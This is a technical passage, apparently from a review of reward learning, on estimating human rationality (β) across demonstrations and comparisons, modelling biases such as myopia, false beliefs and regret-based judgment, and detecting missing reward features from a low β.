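The alternative is to estimate β from feedback about the person's own, unknown reward. For each candidate pair of β_D and β_C, the learner calculates the probability of the feedback under every reward, averages these probabilities weighted by its prior, and keeps the pair with the highest average. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option in one sentence but don't test it.

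The cup task shows why the learner has to average over both kinds of feedback together. Suppose d is either +1 or −1, with equal prior probability. From the demonstrations alone, the best β_D is about 0.85, because the learner concludes that she probably prefers S and demonstrates that preference fairly reliably. From the comparisons alone, the best β_C is about 1.39, and d is probably +1. Each estimate is sensible by itself, but the two assume opposite preferences. With both values fixed, the best shared d gives a log-likelihood of −29.0, which is worse than the fit with a single β.

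If the learner estimates both values jointly, the comparisons make d = +1 far more probable and β_D drops to 0, the same result as in the table. Averaging gives the learner no independent information about the person's reliability, so a low β_D may only restate the conflict.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong β in a ten-by-ten gridworld. Each tile had one of four colours, the bottom-right corner was the goal, and moves had 10% random noise. Each reward assigned a value to each colour, with the four values scaled to unit norm, and there were 1,000 candidate rewards. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. To calibrate β for each type of feedback, the learner queried the simulated person five times on each of four random rewards. It then made five queries about a new, unknown reward.

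They scored the learner by regret, the share of achievable reward lost by acting on the inferred reward. A score of 0 matches the best possible behaviour and 1 matches random behaviour. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, calibration recovered β with a mean error of 0.05 to 0.06, and regret was close to that of a learner given the true β. A learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse when people were very noisy, but lost little when they were more reliable than it assumed.

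They offer three propositions to explain this asymmetry. The third explains most of it: if the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of her true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. The proof compares her choice c with the best option c*. Under the true reward r*, the probability of c is at most exp(β(r*(c) − r*(c*))), and the exponent is negative. In the cup task with d = 1, one demonstration of S has a probability of 0.38 at β = 0.5, 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 5. A few mistakes can therefore lead a learner that assumes a high β to reject the true reward.

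The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof covers the two extremes. At β = 0 the learner keeps its prior, and as β goes to infinity each choice becomes a hard constraint.

Assuming a low β can lead a learner to the wrong reward even if the person is optimal. According to the first proposition, this can't happen, because her true reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β. But the proof compares exp(βr(c)) across rewards and leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, which also depends on the reward. In the cup task, an optimal person with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 always takes L. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives L a probability of 0.73 under those weights but 0.88 under weights of 0 and 1, so it prefers the wrong weights.

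A weaker claim is enough to explain the asymmetry. If the person's choice really is the best of n options, her true reward gives it a probability of at least 1/n at any β. A low β can therefore reduce support for the true reward by only a limited amount per choice, while a high β can remove almost all of it if she makes a mistake. This fits the experiments, where the learner's regret stayed low when it underestimated β, but the error in the inferred weights grew. Ghosal and colleagues attribute that error to changes in the reward that don't affect behaviour.

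A newer experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives similar results for demonstrations. It used simulated experts at four levels of β, trained the learner with each of the four values, and repeated this with 30 random seeds. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it really was. Overall, underestimating β slightly was better than overestimating it.

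### Choosing which feedback to ask for

An active learner chooses its next question by estimating how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty, and that estimate depends on β. Ghosal and colleagues found that even when β is the same for all types of feedback, the most informative type depends on the value of β. Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are reliable, but less informative when they are not. A demonstrator can choose from many options, most of which may reveal little about the reward. The noisier she is, the more often she picks one of those, whereas a comparison can leave them out.

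They then gave simulated people very different levels of reliability, with β at 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. The learner used β both to select questions and to interpret answers, and they tested the true values and the default of 1 for each use. The β used for selecting questions was particularly important. With the default, the learner doesn't account for the greater reliability of comparisons, and it gives too little weight to the ones it collects.

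In another setting, the assumed β was 10 for every feedback type, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Selection went reasonably well because demonstrations were still a good choice, and most of the damage came instead from taking noisy answers too literally.

A common method learns a reward from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. If the person demonstrates badly, a learner with a high default β becomes confident in the wrong reward. The comparisons then seem to contradict that reward, although noise in the demonstrations would explain the disagreement.

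### A study with seven users

Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration with seven people, aged 21 to 58, in the same gridworld. Each person received five rewards, shown as a value for each tile colour, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each reward. To test the learner on one reward, the researchers fitted β to that person's feedback on the other four. This produced 35 trials, one for each person and reward.

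The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The game ran at six steps a second, and if a participant pressed no key, the marker kept sliding in its last direction. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time, a drawing of both paths and a count of the steps spent on each colour.

The fitted β gave better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for active learning from both types of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly.

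The study shows that calibration can help when one type of feedback is much noisier than the other. Because the interface created that difference in noise, the study can't show how large the difference usually is. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they provide less independent evidence than 35 trials from 35 people would. Participants always pursued rewards that the researchers had assigned, so the study doesn't test whether a calibrated β carries over to a person's own preferences.

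Later work on learning from several types of feedback has mostly left that question open. Metz and colleagues built on this study to simulate noise in six types of feedback, and call for studies with people to find realistic noise levels for each type. Baur and colleagues' algorithm trains the reward and action-value networks but does not fit β. Larian and colleagues write a single β for all types. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves estimating β together with the reward to future work.

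### How a fitted β can hide a systematic bias

Two values of β can fit the data well even if the person is not merely noisy. Suppose she prefers L, with d = 1 and β = 2, but takes S out of habit in 40% of her demonstrations. She then shows L in 0.6 × 0.88, or 53%, of them. A learner that knows d will estimate β_D at 0.11, which implies that her demonstrations are almost random, although she picks L 88% of the time when she is not acting out of habit. The fit is perfect, so no test on these two routes can detect the habit unless it affects more than 43% of her demonstrations, in which case she shows L less than half the time.

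Calibration can reveal such a habit if the learner uses several rewards and fits β separately for each. When the assigned reward favours L by one unit, this person's β_D is again 0.11. When it favours S by one unit, her habit and the reward both favour S, so she chooses S 93% of the time and β_D is 2.56. If noise were the only cause, the two values would be similar. Pooling the two sets of choices gives a β_D of about 1, which looks unremarkable but doesn't fit her choices under either reward.

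Ghosal and colleagues examined this kind of variation in simulated people with three biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an extremal bias focused too much on the most intense moments. Optimists and pessimists misjudged how likely good and bad outcomes were. Each simulated person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 under her own distorted view of the task, but no positive β correctly described her behaviour under an accurate one.

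For demonstrations, using a fitted β instead of the default of 1 lowered regret under myopia and extremal bias but not under optimism. When people were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner with a correct model of the biases. Much of the gain seems to come from avoiding overconfidence. For myopic demonstrations, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought results closer to those of the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

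The fitted β was nearly the same for every reward under myopia, but it varied under optimism, as it does in the habit example. A stable β does not guarantee that the learner will infer the reward accurately. Under severe myopia, β was stable and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour well, but the learner still did worse than one with a correct model of the bias, because almost every candidate reward explained the short-sighted behaviour equally well.

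Bias in people's comparisons can be strong enough to reverse a language model's answers. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's comparisons of responses. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated annotators who preferred the response with a cognitive bias three times out of four. On CogBias, a dataset of questions designed to provoke such biases, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before RLHF. Afterwards it did so about 1.7% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Changing a single β only rescales the reward differences, so the response preferred in most comparisons still gets the higher reward.

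Horter and colleagues raised the figure to 67.6% by giving each comparison its own β, which was lower when a second language model classified the chosen response as biased. If three answers to the same comparison choose the biased response and one chooses the unbiased response, the learned reward favours the unbiased response only when that one answer's β is more than three times the β of the others. Random values of β failed as badly as fixed ones.

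Since this β depends on the answer the person gave, it works as a weight on the evidence and no longer describes how noisily she chooses. The model's probabilities for her two possible answers wouldn't add up to one. The information about which answers to distrust comes from the judge, which the researchers corrected using 20 labelled examples of each bias. For the four types of bias on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the method improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

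## Testing whether the assumed way of deciding is wrong

In a choice between two routes, systematic bias can reverse a person's apparent preference, while noise can only weaken it. Someone who wants the long route L may demonstrate the short route S most of the time and still prefer L in comparisons, because of something the learner's human model leaves out about how she plans, what she believes or which options she notices. It may also be that the demonstrations are sound and the model of comparisons is wrong.

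A wrong assumption creates a conflict only if it affects the two kinds of feedback differently. If a bias pushes demonstrations and comparisons equally far towards S, the learner infers the same wrong reward from both. So it matters whether each bias acts while the person steers, while she watches recordings, or both.

In the cup task, she demonstrated L 6 times out of 20 and chose L in 16 of 20 comparisons. Suppose she wants L, with d = 1 and β = 1.39 for both kinds of feedback. Without bias, she would choose L 80% of the time in each.

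### Short-sighted planning

A demonstrator has to look ahead to the consequences of each movement, while someone comparing two complete recordings can see the consequences on the screen. Myopia should therefore affect demonstrations more than comparisons.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, express biases like this as changes to the Bellman equation, the standard rule for computing the value of a state from the rewards and values that follow it:

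V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ by taking action a in state s. One kind of myopic person uses a discount factor γ below the true one. Another looks only h steps ahead.

In the cup task, suppose that the extra length of L carries a penalty of 0.6 as soon as the arm swings away from the laptop, while the laptop penalty of 1.6 on route S arrives k steps later. A myopic person plans as if d = 1.6γᵏ − 0.6. With γ = 0.5 and the laptop five steps away, d is −0.55 and she demonstrates L only 32% of the time. As γ approaches zero, this falls to 30%, the observed share. The recordings show her both penalties, so she still picks L in 80% of comparisons. A single reward and a single β then account for both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

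Myopia also predicts that she will demonstrate L 80% of the time if the laptop is moved to where the two routes split, because the penalty then comes immediately. If she took S out of habit, moving the laptop would make no difference.

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of such biases on simulated people, because nobody can observe a real person's true reward. In 20 random environments with 64 candidate rewards each, they compared a learner that knew the correct bias with one that assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. They scored each learner by log loss, which is low when the learner gives high probability to the true reward. Assuming the wrong model worsened inference far more than the biases themselves did, and the Boltzmann learner could score worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior.

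In one of their gridworlds, for example, a myopic person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner assumes she considered both, so it infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Some of this error may come from fixing β at 10, since Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β makes a learner less overconfident about myopic demonstrations.

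The learner's model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the Boltzmann learner, and so did one that confused the two kinds of myopia.

With the correct model, biased demonstrations can be more informative than optimal ones. In a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. The learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, and the log loss fell to 0.690. This is a reason to model a suspected bias before discarding the demonstrations.

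### False beliefs about what actions do

A person may plan far enough ahead but misjudge the results of her actions. Chan and colleagues model this by changing the probabilities in the Bellman equation. For someone who overestimates her control over chance events, they raise each probability to a power n and rescale the results to sum to one. With n = 2, an accident that happens 20% of the time seems to her only 6% likely. For an optimist, they multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(ω(r + γV)), where a larger ω makes good outcomes seem more likely, and then rescale.

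Suppose the person demonstrates by drawing a route on a screen, and she doesn't know that the arm sags towards the laptop when it follows route S. She expects a laptop penalty of 0.5 units instead of 2. She therefore plans as if d = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2 and draws L only 43% of the time. She still favours L when she compares recordings of the real arm, because she can see the sag in them.

If she compared drawings of the two routes instead, she would rely on the same false belief both times. Her demonstrations and comparisons would then agree, so the learner would infer the wrong reward with no conflict in the data to reveal the error.

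In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomized trial of how such beliefs affect feedback. Their 211 participants, mostly students, helped plan a character's route past holes in the ground to a cookie. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Nobody saw the character move, so they could not check what they had read. Participants compared routes, corrected them by dragging points, and placed obstacles that forced the character to replan.

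Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how close it came to the best routes for slippery ground. The instructions changed how risky participants thought the edges were, and this perceived risk predicted their feedback. The instructions' effect on feedback through perceived risk was 0.59 standard deviations when the pictures showed grass and 0.33 when they showed ice.

The instructions also had an effect that perceived risk did not explain, so some participants may have chosen what they thought the text recommended. The trial randomized the instructions but not perceived risk, so the two estimates assume that nothing else influenced both perceived risk and feedback.

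The trial found no significant difference in how strongly beliefs affected comparisons, corrections and obstacles, so switching among these types of feedback would probably not have exposed a false belief. The analysis used only demonstrations that participants gave before they read the instructions, so it does not show whether beliefs shift demonstrations by the same amount.

### Options the person did not have

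A demonstrator may not have considered all the options that the learner counts, like the shopper who overlooked the cheap peanuts. The sum in the choice formula then includes routes she never considered, and the learner treats them as routes she rejected. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person sees both options on the screen.

Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong choice set in four gridworlds with lava and a goal. Their simulated person always chose the best route in her choice set, meaning the routes available to her. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on what was inferred from the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Regret depended mainly on whether the best route overall was available to her.

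| Best route available to the person? | How the two sets relate | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The learner's set is part of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | The learner's set contains all of the person's | −0.04 |
| Yes | Each set has routes that the other lacks | −0.001 |
| No | The learner's set contains all of the person's | 0.23 |
| No | Each set has routes that the other lacks | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to behaviour. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, with regret up to 24.7.

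In the worst cases, the learner inferred the opposite of the truth. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a person can choose only between two poor routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumes that she chose from a set in which every other route was shorter and had less lava. Her choice is the worst in that set, so the learner infers that she likes lava and long routes.

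The same thing can happen with the cup. Suppose a stiff joint keeps the person from guiding the arm along L. Her real alternative to S is a route of the same length that passes directly over the laptop, so she takes S to protect the laptop. But the learner assumes she chose between S and L. At β = 2, it gives S a probability of 0.12 under her true weights and 0.88 under a reward that depends only on length. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward by about seven.

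Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a large choice set, which makes the worst case less likely but doesn't always help. In another of their experiments, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The learner considered all of those routes plus one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra route led to a very inaccurate inference and a regret of 0.67.

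The order of the demonstrations can reveal that the person didn't know about an option at first. Suppose she took S in her first 12 demonstrations, then discovered L and took it in 6 of the remaining 8. If the order were random, all six demonstrations of L would fall among the last eight less than once in a thousand sessions. She also took L in 75% of those last eight, which is close to the 80% of comparisons in which she chose it.

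### Comparisons that judge decisions instead of outcomes

The explanations so far treat the comparisons as sound. But the learner may be wrong about what people judge when they compare. The usual model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip and tend to prefer the higher sum, which researchers call the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip σ is

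regret(σ) = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in σ + V*(end)],

where V* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a state. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret, even if it shows only costs. The probability of choosing a clip then follows the Boltzmann formula with regret, taken as negative, in place of the reward. When chance matters, the model measures each action by its expected result, so a lucky outcome doesn't excuse a bad decision.

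The summed-reward and regret models agree when chance plays no part and both recordings start in the same state and run to the end of the task. They can differ for shorter clips. Suppose the cup recordings stop just before the laptop. The clip of L includes the extra length, which lowers its reward by 0.6, but the clip of S doesn't include its penalty yet. A person with β = 1.39 who judges by summed reward would choose L 30% of the time. If she judges by regret, she also counts the penalty of 1.6 that S is about to incur, and would choose L 80% of the time.

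A learner that assumes she chooses by summed reward infers that she likes long routes, because she chose the longer movement and nothing else in the clip justifies that choice. But when she demonstrates the task without the laptop, she mostly takes the short route. This conflict should disappear if the recordings show complete deliveries.

Knox and colleagues tested the models with 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Participants learned to drive a delivery van through a grid where the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller values. They then compared pairs of short clips. The researchers knew the true reward, so they had to fit only its scale. They then tested how well each model predicted answers not used for fitting.

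The mean log loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for people's actual answers. Regret was the better model, but it still left most of the variation in the answers unexplained. In another test, people chose clips that ended in better positions more often, even when the difference in summed reward was held constant. This is direct evidence that they considered more than the reward within the clip.

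With only about 18 to 90 comparisons, the learner that assumed regret also found a reward that produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward learner did. With larger samples, both always found one. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward learner, which would otherwise have done worse than random driving.

The regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely to be true in tasks they don't know well. It is also harder to compute, because V* changes whenever the learner revises the reward.

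### Beliefs about what the robot can do

When a person compares clips of a robot, she may imagine what the robot will do next. The regret model assumes that she imagines optimal behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that she imagines the behaviour she expects from this particular robot. Their model replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with A(σ), the sum of the advantages of the actions in the clip, with later actions discounted. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than what she expects the robot to do in the same state, assuming the robot behaves as she expects afterwards.

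A difference in skill between the person and the robot can make demonstrations and comparisons disagree even if the person makes no mistakes. Suppose a spill on the laptop would reduce the reward by 8 units. She estimates a 2% risk of a spill on route S when she guides the arm, so the expected penalty is 0.16. L has a penalty of 0.6 for its extra length, so she demonstrates L only 35% of the time. If the robot has a 20% risk of a spill on S, the expected penalty is 1.6, and she prefers L in 80% of comparisons. Both answers follow from the same reward. The learner's mistake is to assume that she and the robot are equally skilled.

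Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect comparisons. Before comparing videos of a simulated self-driving car, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw neither video. Every pair that participants compared showed two examples of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

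Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. A crash video may also make people care more about safety in general, as well as lowering their opinion of the car. It would then change both the reward and the belief, and the study cannot separate these effects.

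In a simulated gridworld with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the robot acted at random and how often the person assumed it did. When the robot never acted at random, average return fell from 7.92 to 3.47 if the person assumed a rate of 50%. When the robot acted at random half the time, average return was −7.36 if the person assumed the correct rate and −8.45 if the person assumed no random actions. The correct assumption was usually best, but when the real rate was 10%, assuming no random actions led to a higher return than assuming 10%.

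### Training people to fit the model

The learner can keep its model of comparisons if people can learn to compare in the way the model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to do this in the delivery game. Within each experiment, participants in every condition learned the same reward, so differences in their answers should reflect how they used the reward to compare.

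First, they showed participants either the summed reward or the regret of each clip. Each condition had between 39 and 43 people, and both displays moved answers towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01). A learner cannot use this method to diagnose a conflict, because calculating either number requires the reward it is trying to find.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues next taught people to calculate either summed reward or regret and gave them practice with feedback. Both kinds of training worked in the delivery game (p < 0.01, with ten people per condition). When they repeated the experiment with people who trained in the delivery game but then compared clips from a spaceship game with a different reward, training in summed reward carried over but training in regret did not. They suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and note that the untrained group's answers already fitted regret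 fairly well.

The final experiments changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers slightly towards summed reward (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes significantly shifted answers towards regret instead. The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per condition, and the tests counted individual answers instead of people, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

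None of these experiments collected demonstrations, but the same methods could help explain why a person's demonstrations and comparisons conflict. Suppose the learner assumes that she compares clips by their summed reward, and her comparisons start to agree with her demonstrations after she learns to compare them that way. Her reward should be the same as before, so the conflict probably came from the learner's wrong assumption about how she originally compared clips.

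The learner needs to test whether her comparisons changed after training. Suppose she picked L in 16 of 20 comparisons before training and picks it in 12 of 20 afterward. Her comparisons no longer differ significantly from her demonstrations at the 0.05 level (p ≈ 0.06), but the drop from 16 to 12 isn't significant either (p ≈ 0.17). If she instead picks L in only 8 of 20, the drop is significant (p ≈ 0.01) and little of the conflict remains. An untrained control group would show whether practice alone has the same effect.

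The training must also not tell her what to value. If it teaches her to add up length and laptop penalty, she may stop considering the distance between the cup and her body. The conflict would then shrink because the training had hidden a missing feature. Teaching a general rule, such as judging only what happens within the clip, and letting her decide what counts as good is safer.

Even if the conflict does not shrink, the model of comparisons may still be wrong, because the training may have failed, as it did for regret in the spaceship game. The bias may also be in the demonstrations.

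### Predicting feedback that the learner has not seen

Another way to test a rival human model is to see how well it predicts new feedback of both kinds.

1. Write the rival model as a likelihood with as few parameters as possible, such as a single discount factor for demonstrations.
2. Fit one shared reward and these parameters to both kinds of feedback, leaving out some situations completely.
3. Calculate the log loss for the omitted demonstrations and the omitted comparisons separately.
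4. Repeat this for the Boltzmann model with a separate β for each kind of feedback, and for two separate rewards.

The rival model is promising if its shared reward predicts both kinds of feedback about as well as the two separate rewards do. If it predicts demonstrations better but comparisons worse, it has not resolved the conflict.

Leaving out choices at random is a weak test because, with only S and L and the laptop in one place, one extra parameter may be enough to match any share of L. Suppose instead that the learner fits its models to demonstrations with the laptop in its original position, then predicts the person's choices when the laptop is moved to where the routes part. The extreme myopia model predicts L in 80% of demonstrations, the pure noise model in 50%, and the fixed habit model in 30%. If the person demonstrates L in 16 of 20 trials, the log loss per demonstration is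 0.50 for myopia, 0.69 for noise and 1.03 for habit.

A model that predicts better may still give a worse reward. Suppose the person wants S but has an extremal bias, so she judges recordings by their worst moment. The close pass by the laptop weighs heavily in her judgment, while the drawback of a longer route is spread over many moments and hardly affects it. She may then demonstrate S and choose L in comparisons, just like the myopic person who wants L. The extremal and myopic models can fit the original data equally well and imply opposite rewards.

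In the training experiments, people who learned to judge by summed reward gave answers that fitted the summed-reward model better than the control group's did, but the reward learned from their answers led to worse behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial identifiability. Knox and colleagues had shown that adding the same constant to the reward of every step leaves all summed-reward comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. If each step has a reward of −1 and the constant is 2, the robot receives 1 for every step and may do best by never finishing the task. In the spaceship game, training people to judge by regret did not improve the fit, but the learned rewards more often produced near-optimal behaviour.

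The researchers could see these differences because they knew the true reward. A learner working with a person's own preferences has only predictive scores, so it should also check whether the models that predict well infer the same reward. If they don't, it needs feedback from situations where their predictions differ.

### The pattern each wrong assumption predicts

These patterns assume that only one assumption is wrong at a time.

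| Assumption that fails | Effect on demonstrations | Effect on comparisons | Telltale pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person looks as far ahead as the learner assumes | She avoids immediate costs and accepts larger later ones | Little effect if recordings are complete | The disagreement grows as the consequences move further into the future |
| She knows what actions will do | She follows the plan that would be best if her beliefs were true | The same shift if she judges plans; less if she sees results | The disagreement appears when recordings show real results, and shrinks if she learns from them |
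| She chose from the options that the learner lists | She takes the best option she knows of and can carry out | None, because both options are on the screen | A route that wins comparisons is absent from her demonstrations until she discovers it or becomes able to take it |
| She adds up the reward within each clip | None | She favours clips with good decisions, including those that end in a promising position | The disagreement depends on where clips start and end |
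| She gives every moment of a recording its full weight | None if the bias affects only watching | She avoids recordings with one very bad moment and overlooks small, steady costs | The disagreement grows when a cost is spread over more steps |
| She expects the robot to be as skilled as she is | They reflect her own skill | They reflect the skill she expects from the robot | Her comparisons change after she watches the robot succeed or fail, but her demonstrations do not |

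## Testing whether the reward is missing a feature

A better human model cannot resolve a conflict if the person cares about something the reward leaves out. She may plan far ahead, hold true beliefs and know all her options, but a learner that weighs only length and laptop penalty will still treat her choices as mistakes. Bobu and colleagues developed a way to detect this from the feedback itself. Their learner infers β along with the reward, and they take a low β for every candidate reward as a sign that none is right.

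### Situational confidence

The learner keeps a joint belief, meaning a probability for every combination of weights w and rationality coefficient β. After a demonstration ξ_D it applies Bayes' rule:

P(w, β | ξ_D) ∝ P(ξ_D | w, β) P(w, β).

The likelihood is the Boltzmann formula for demonstrations. Every list of weights has unit norm, because otherwise a larger reward could have the same effect as a higher β. Nobody can compute this belief exactly for a robot arm, so Bobu and colleagues approximate it.

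1. They let each of the three weights (for inefficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop) be 0, 0.5 or 1. After rescaling to unit norm, this leaves 19 different candidate rewards.
2. They allow nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and start with equal probability on all 171 combinations.
3. The Boltzmann formula needs a sum over all the paths the person could have shown. They replace it with a sum over 1,500 sampled paths, each of which a planner optimized for some random choice of weights.

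If the person's reward is among the 19 candidates, her path will be nearly optimal for it, and the belief will concentrate on that reward's weights with a high β. If she wants something else, her path will be poor under every candidate, and each can fit it only with a low β, which treats her choices as almost random.

A third route in the cup task, B, shows why. It swings wide of the person's body. It is three units longer than S and passes just as close to the laptop, so its laptop penalty is also two units. The weights can't favour length or closeness to the laptop, so B is never better than S and always worse than L. With these three routes, no candidate can give B a probability above one third, and B reaches one third only at β = 0. At β = 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give it 4%. If a person keeps demonstrating B, β therefore falls to the bottom of its range for every candidate.

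Bobu and colleagues turn this into a rule for raising a flag. For each w, the learner finds the most probable β given that w. If this value is below a threshold ε for every w, it raises the flag:

arg max over β of P(β | w, feedback) < ε, for all w.

If even one candidate reward has a β above the threshold ε, the test does not flag a missing feature. The right ε depends on the task, because the size of β depends on the units of the features. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting ε with a few simulated demonstrations, some that follow a reward in the hypothesis space and some that follow a reward outside it.

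The learner's next step should depend on its job. If it shares a task with the person and a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, it can stop and ask what she meant. A robot that already has a sensible task, and treats her input as optional advice, can ignore input that it can't explain. It can also learn less from such input by averaging over β when it plans, because feedback with a low β barely changes its belief about the weights. Averaging needs no threshold, but like ignoring the input, it only limits the damage. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) also raises the possibility of switching to a richer hypothesis space when β is low everywhere, which would require more data and computation.

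### A fast estimate for physical corrections

A person can also correct a robot by pushing the arm while it moves. The robot has to respond at once, and updating the full joint belief is too slow, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β first, without reference to the weights. They assume the person decides what feature values the new path should have, then looks for an easy push that produces them. If she pushed much harder than those feature values required, she was probably trying to change something else.

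The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the push, written as a list of the torques the person applies to the joints, and ‖u‖² is the sum of their squares, which measures effort. u\* is the smallest push that would have given the path the same feature values. k is the number of torques in the list, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort compared with the other costs.

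The formula for β̂ follows from the Boltzmann model. The pushes being compared all lead to the same feature values, so the reward cancels and only effort distinguishes them. Approximating the integral over pushes gives a log-likelihood of −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) log β plus a constant, and β̂ is the value of β that maximizes it.

Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and the person's push has ‖u‖² = 10. If she presses almost straight down and the smallest push with the same effect on the distance to the table has ‖u\*‖² = 9, then β̂ = 3.5. If she pushes mostly sideways and happens to lower the cup a little, the smallest push might have ‖u\*‖² = 3, and β̂ falls to 0.5. Changing λ multiplies all the estimates by the same factor, so its value doesn't matter as long as the robot compares only estimates that used the same λ.

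To interpret β̂, the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. They fitted one distribution to the estimates from pushes aimed at a known feature and another to the estimates from the other pushes. The robot uses these distributions to estimate how likely it is that a known feature explains a new push. The less likely this is, the more the robot scales down its usual change to the weights. People often disturb several features with one push, so the robot makes a separate estimate for each feature.

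### Four scenarios with twelve demonstrators

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner always had the same three features, but the instructions varied.

| Instruction | Feature in the learner's reward? | Belief after one demonstration | Belief after all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
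| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the right weights for 10 of the 12 people | The right weights, with β around 1 |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every candidate | Still more probability on the lowest β |
| The same, with the person in a different place | No, but laptop distance was correlated with it | High β on the laptop weights for some people, low β for others | Low β, slightly higher for the laptop weights |
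| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | The right weights, with a fairly high β |

The first two scenarios matched the method's predictions. Even in the first, though, β peaked at 100 for a single good demonstration but at only about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop. A threshold chosen from clean demonstrations could easily be too high for a real group of people.

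In the third scenario, some people's paths kept the cup away from both the laptop and their bodies. The learner had a feature for the laptop but none for the body, so it inferred with high confidence that these people were protecting the laptop. Poorly explained demonstrations led to low β in the second scenario but not for these paths, although Bobu's short summary of the work reports that they always did.

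The same thing happens in the cup task if the person sits next to the laptop. Route L then avoids both, and she chooses it to keep coffee off her clothes. A learner with weights of 0 on length and 1 on the laptop penalty predicts L almost perfectly at β = 100, so the test won't flag a missing feature at any threshold. If she later moves her chair next to L, the robot will carry the coffee past her, because nothing in its learned reward penalizes that.

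Other people in the third scenario ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and β was low for them. Their demonstrations also lowered the confidence of the combined belief. In the cup task, if 3 of 10 demonstrations take B and 7 take L, the best β for the laptop-only weights drops from the top of the range to about 0.8. More demonstrations help only if they separate the two features. If she always sits next to the laptop and always takes L, a hundred more demonstrations will increase the learner's confidence in the wrong reward.

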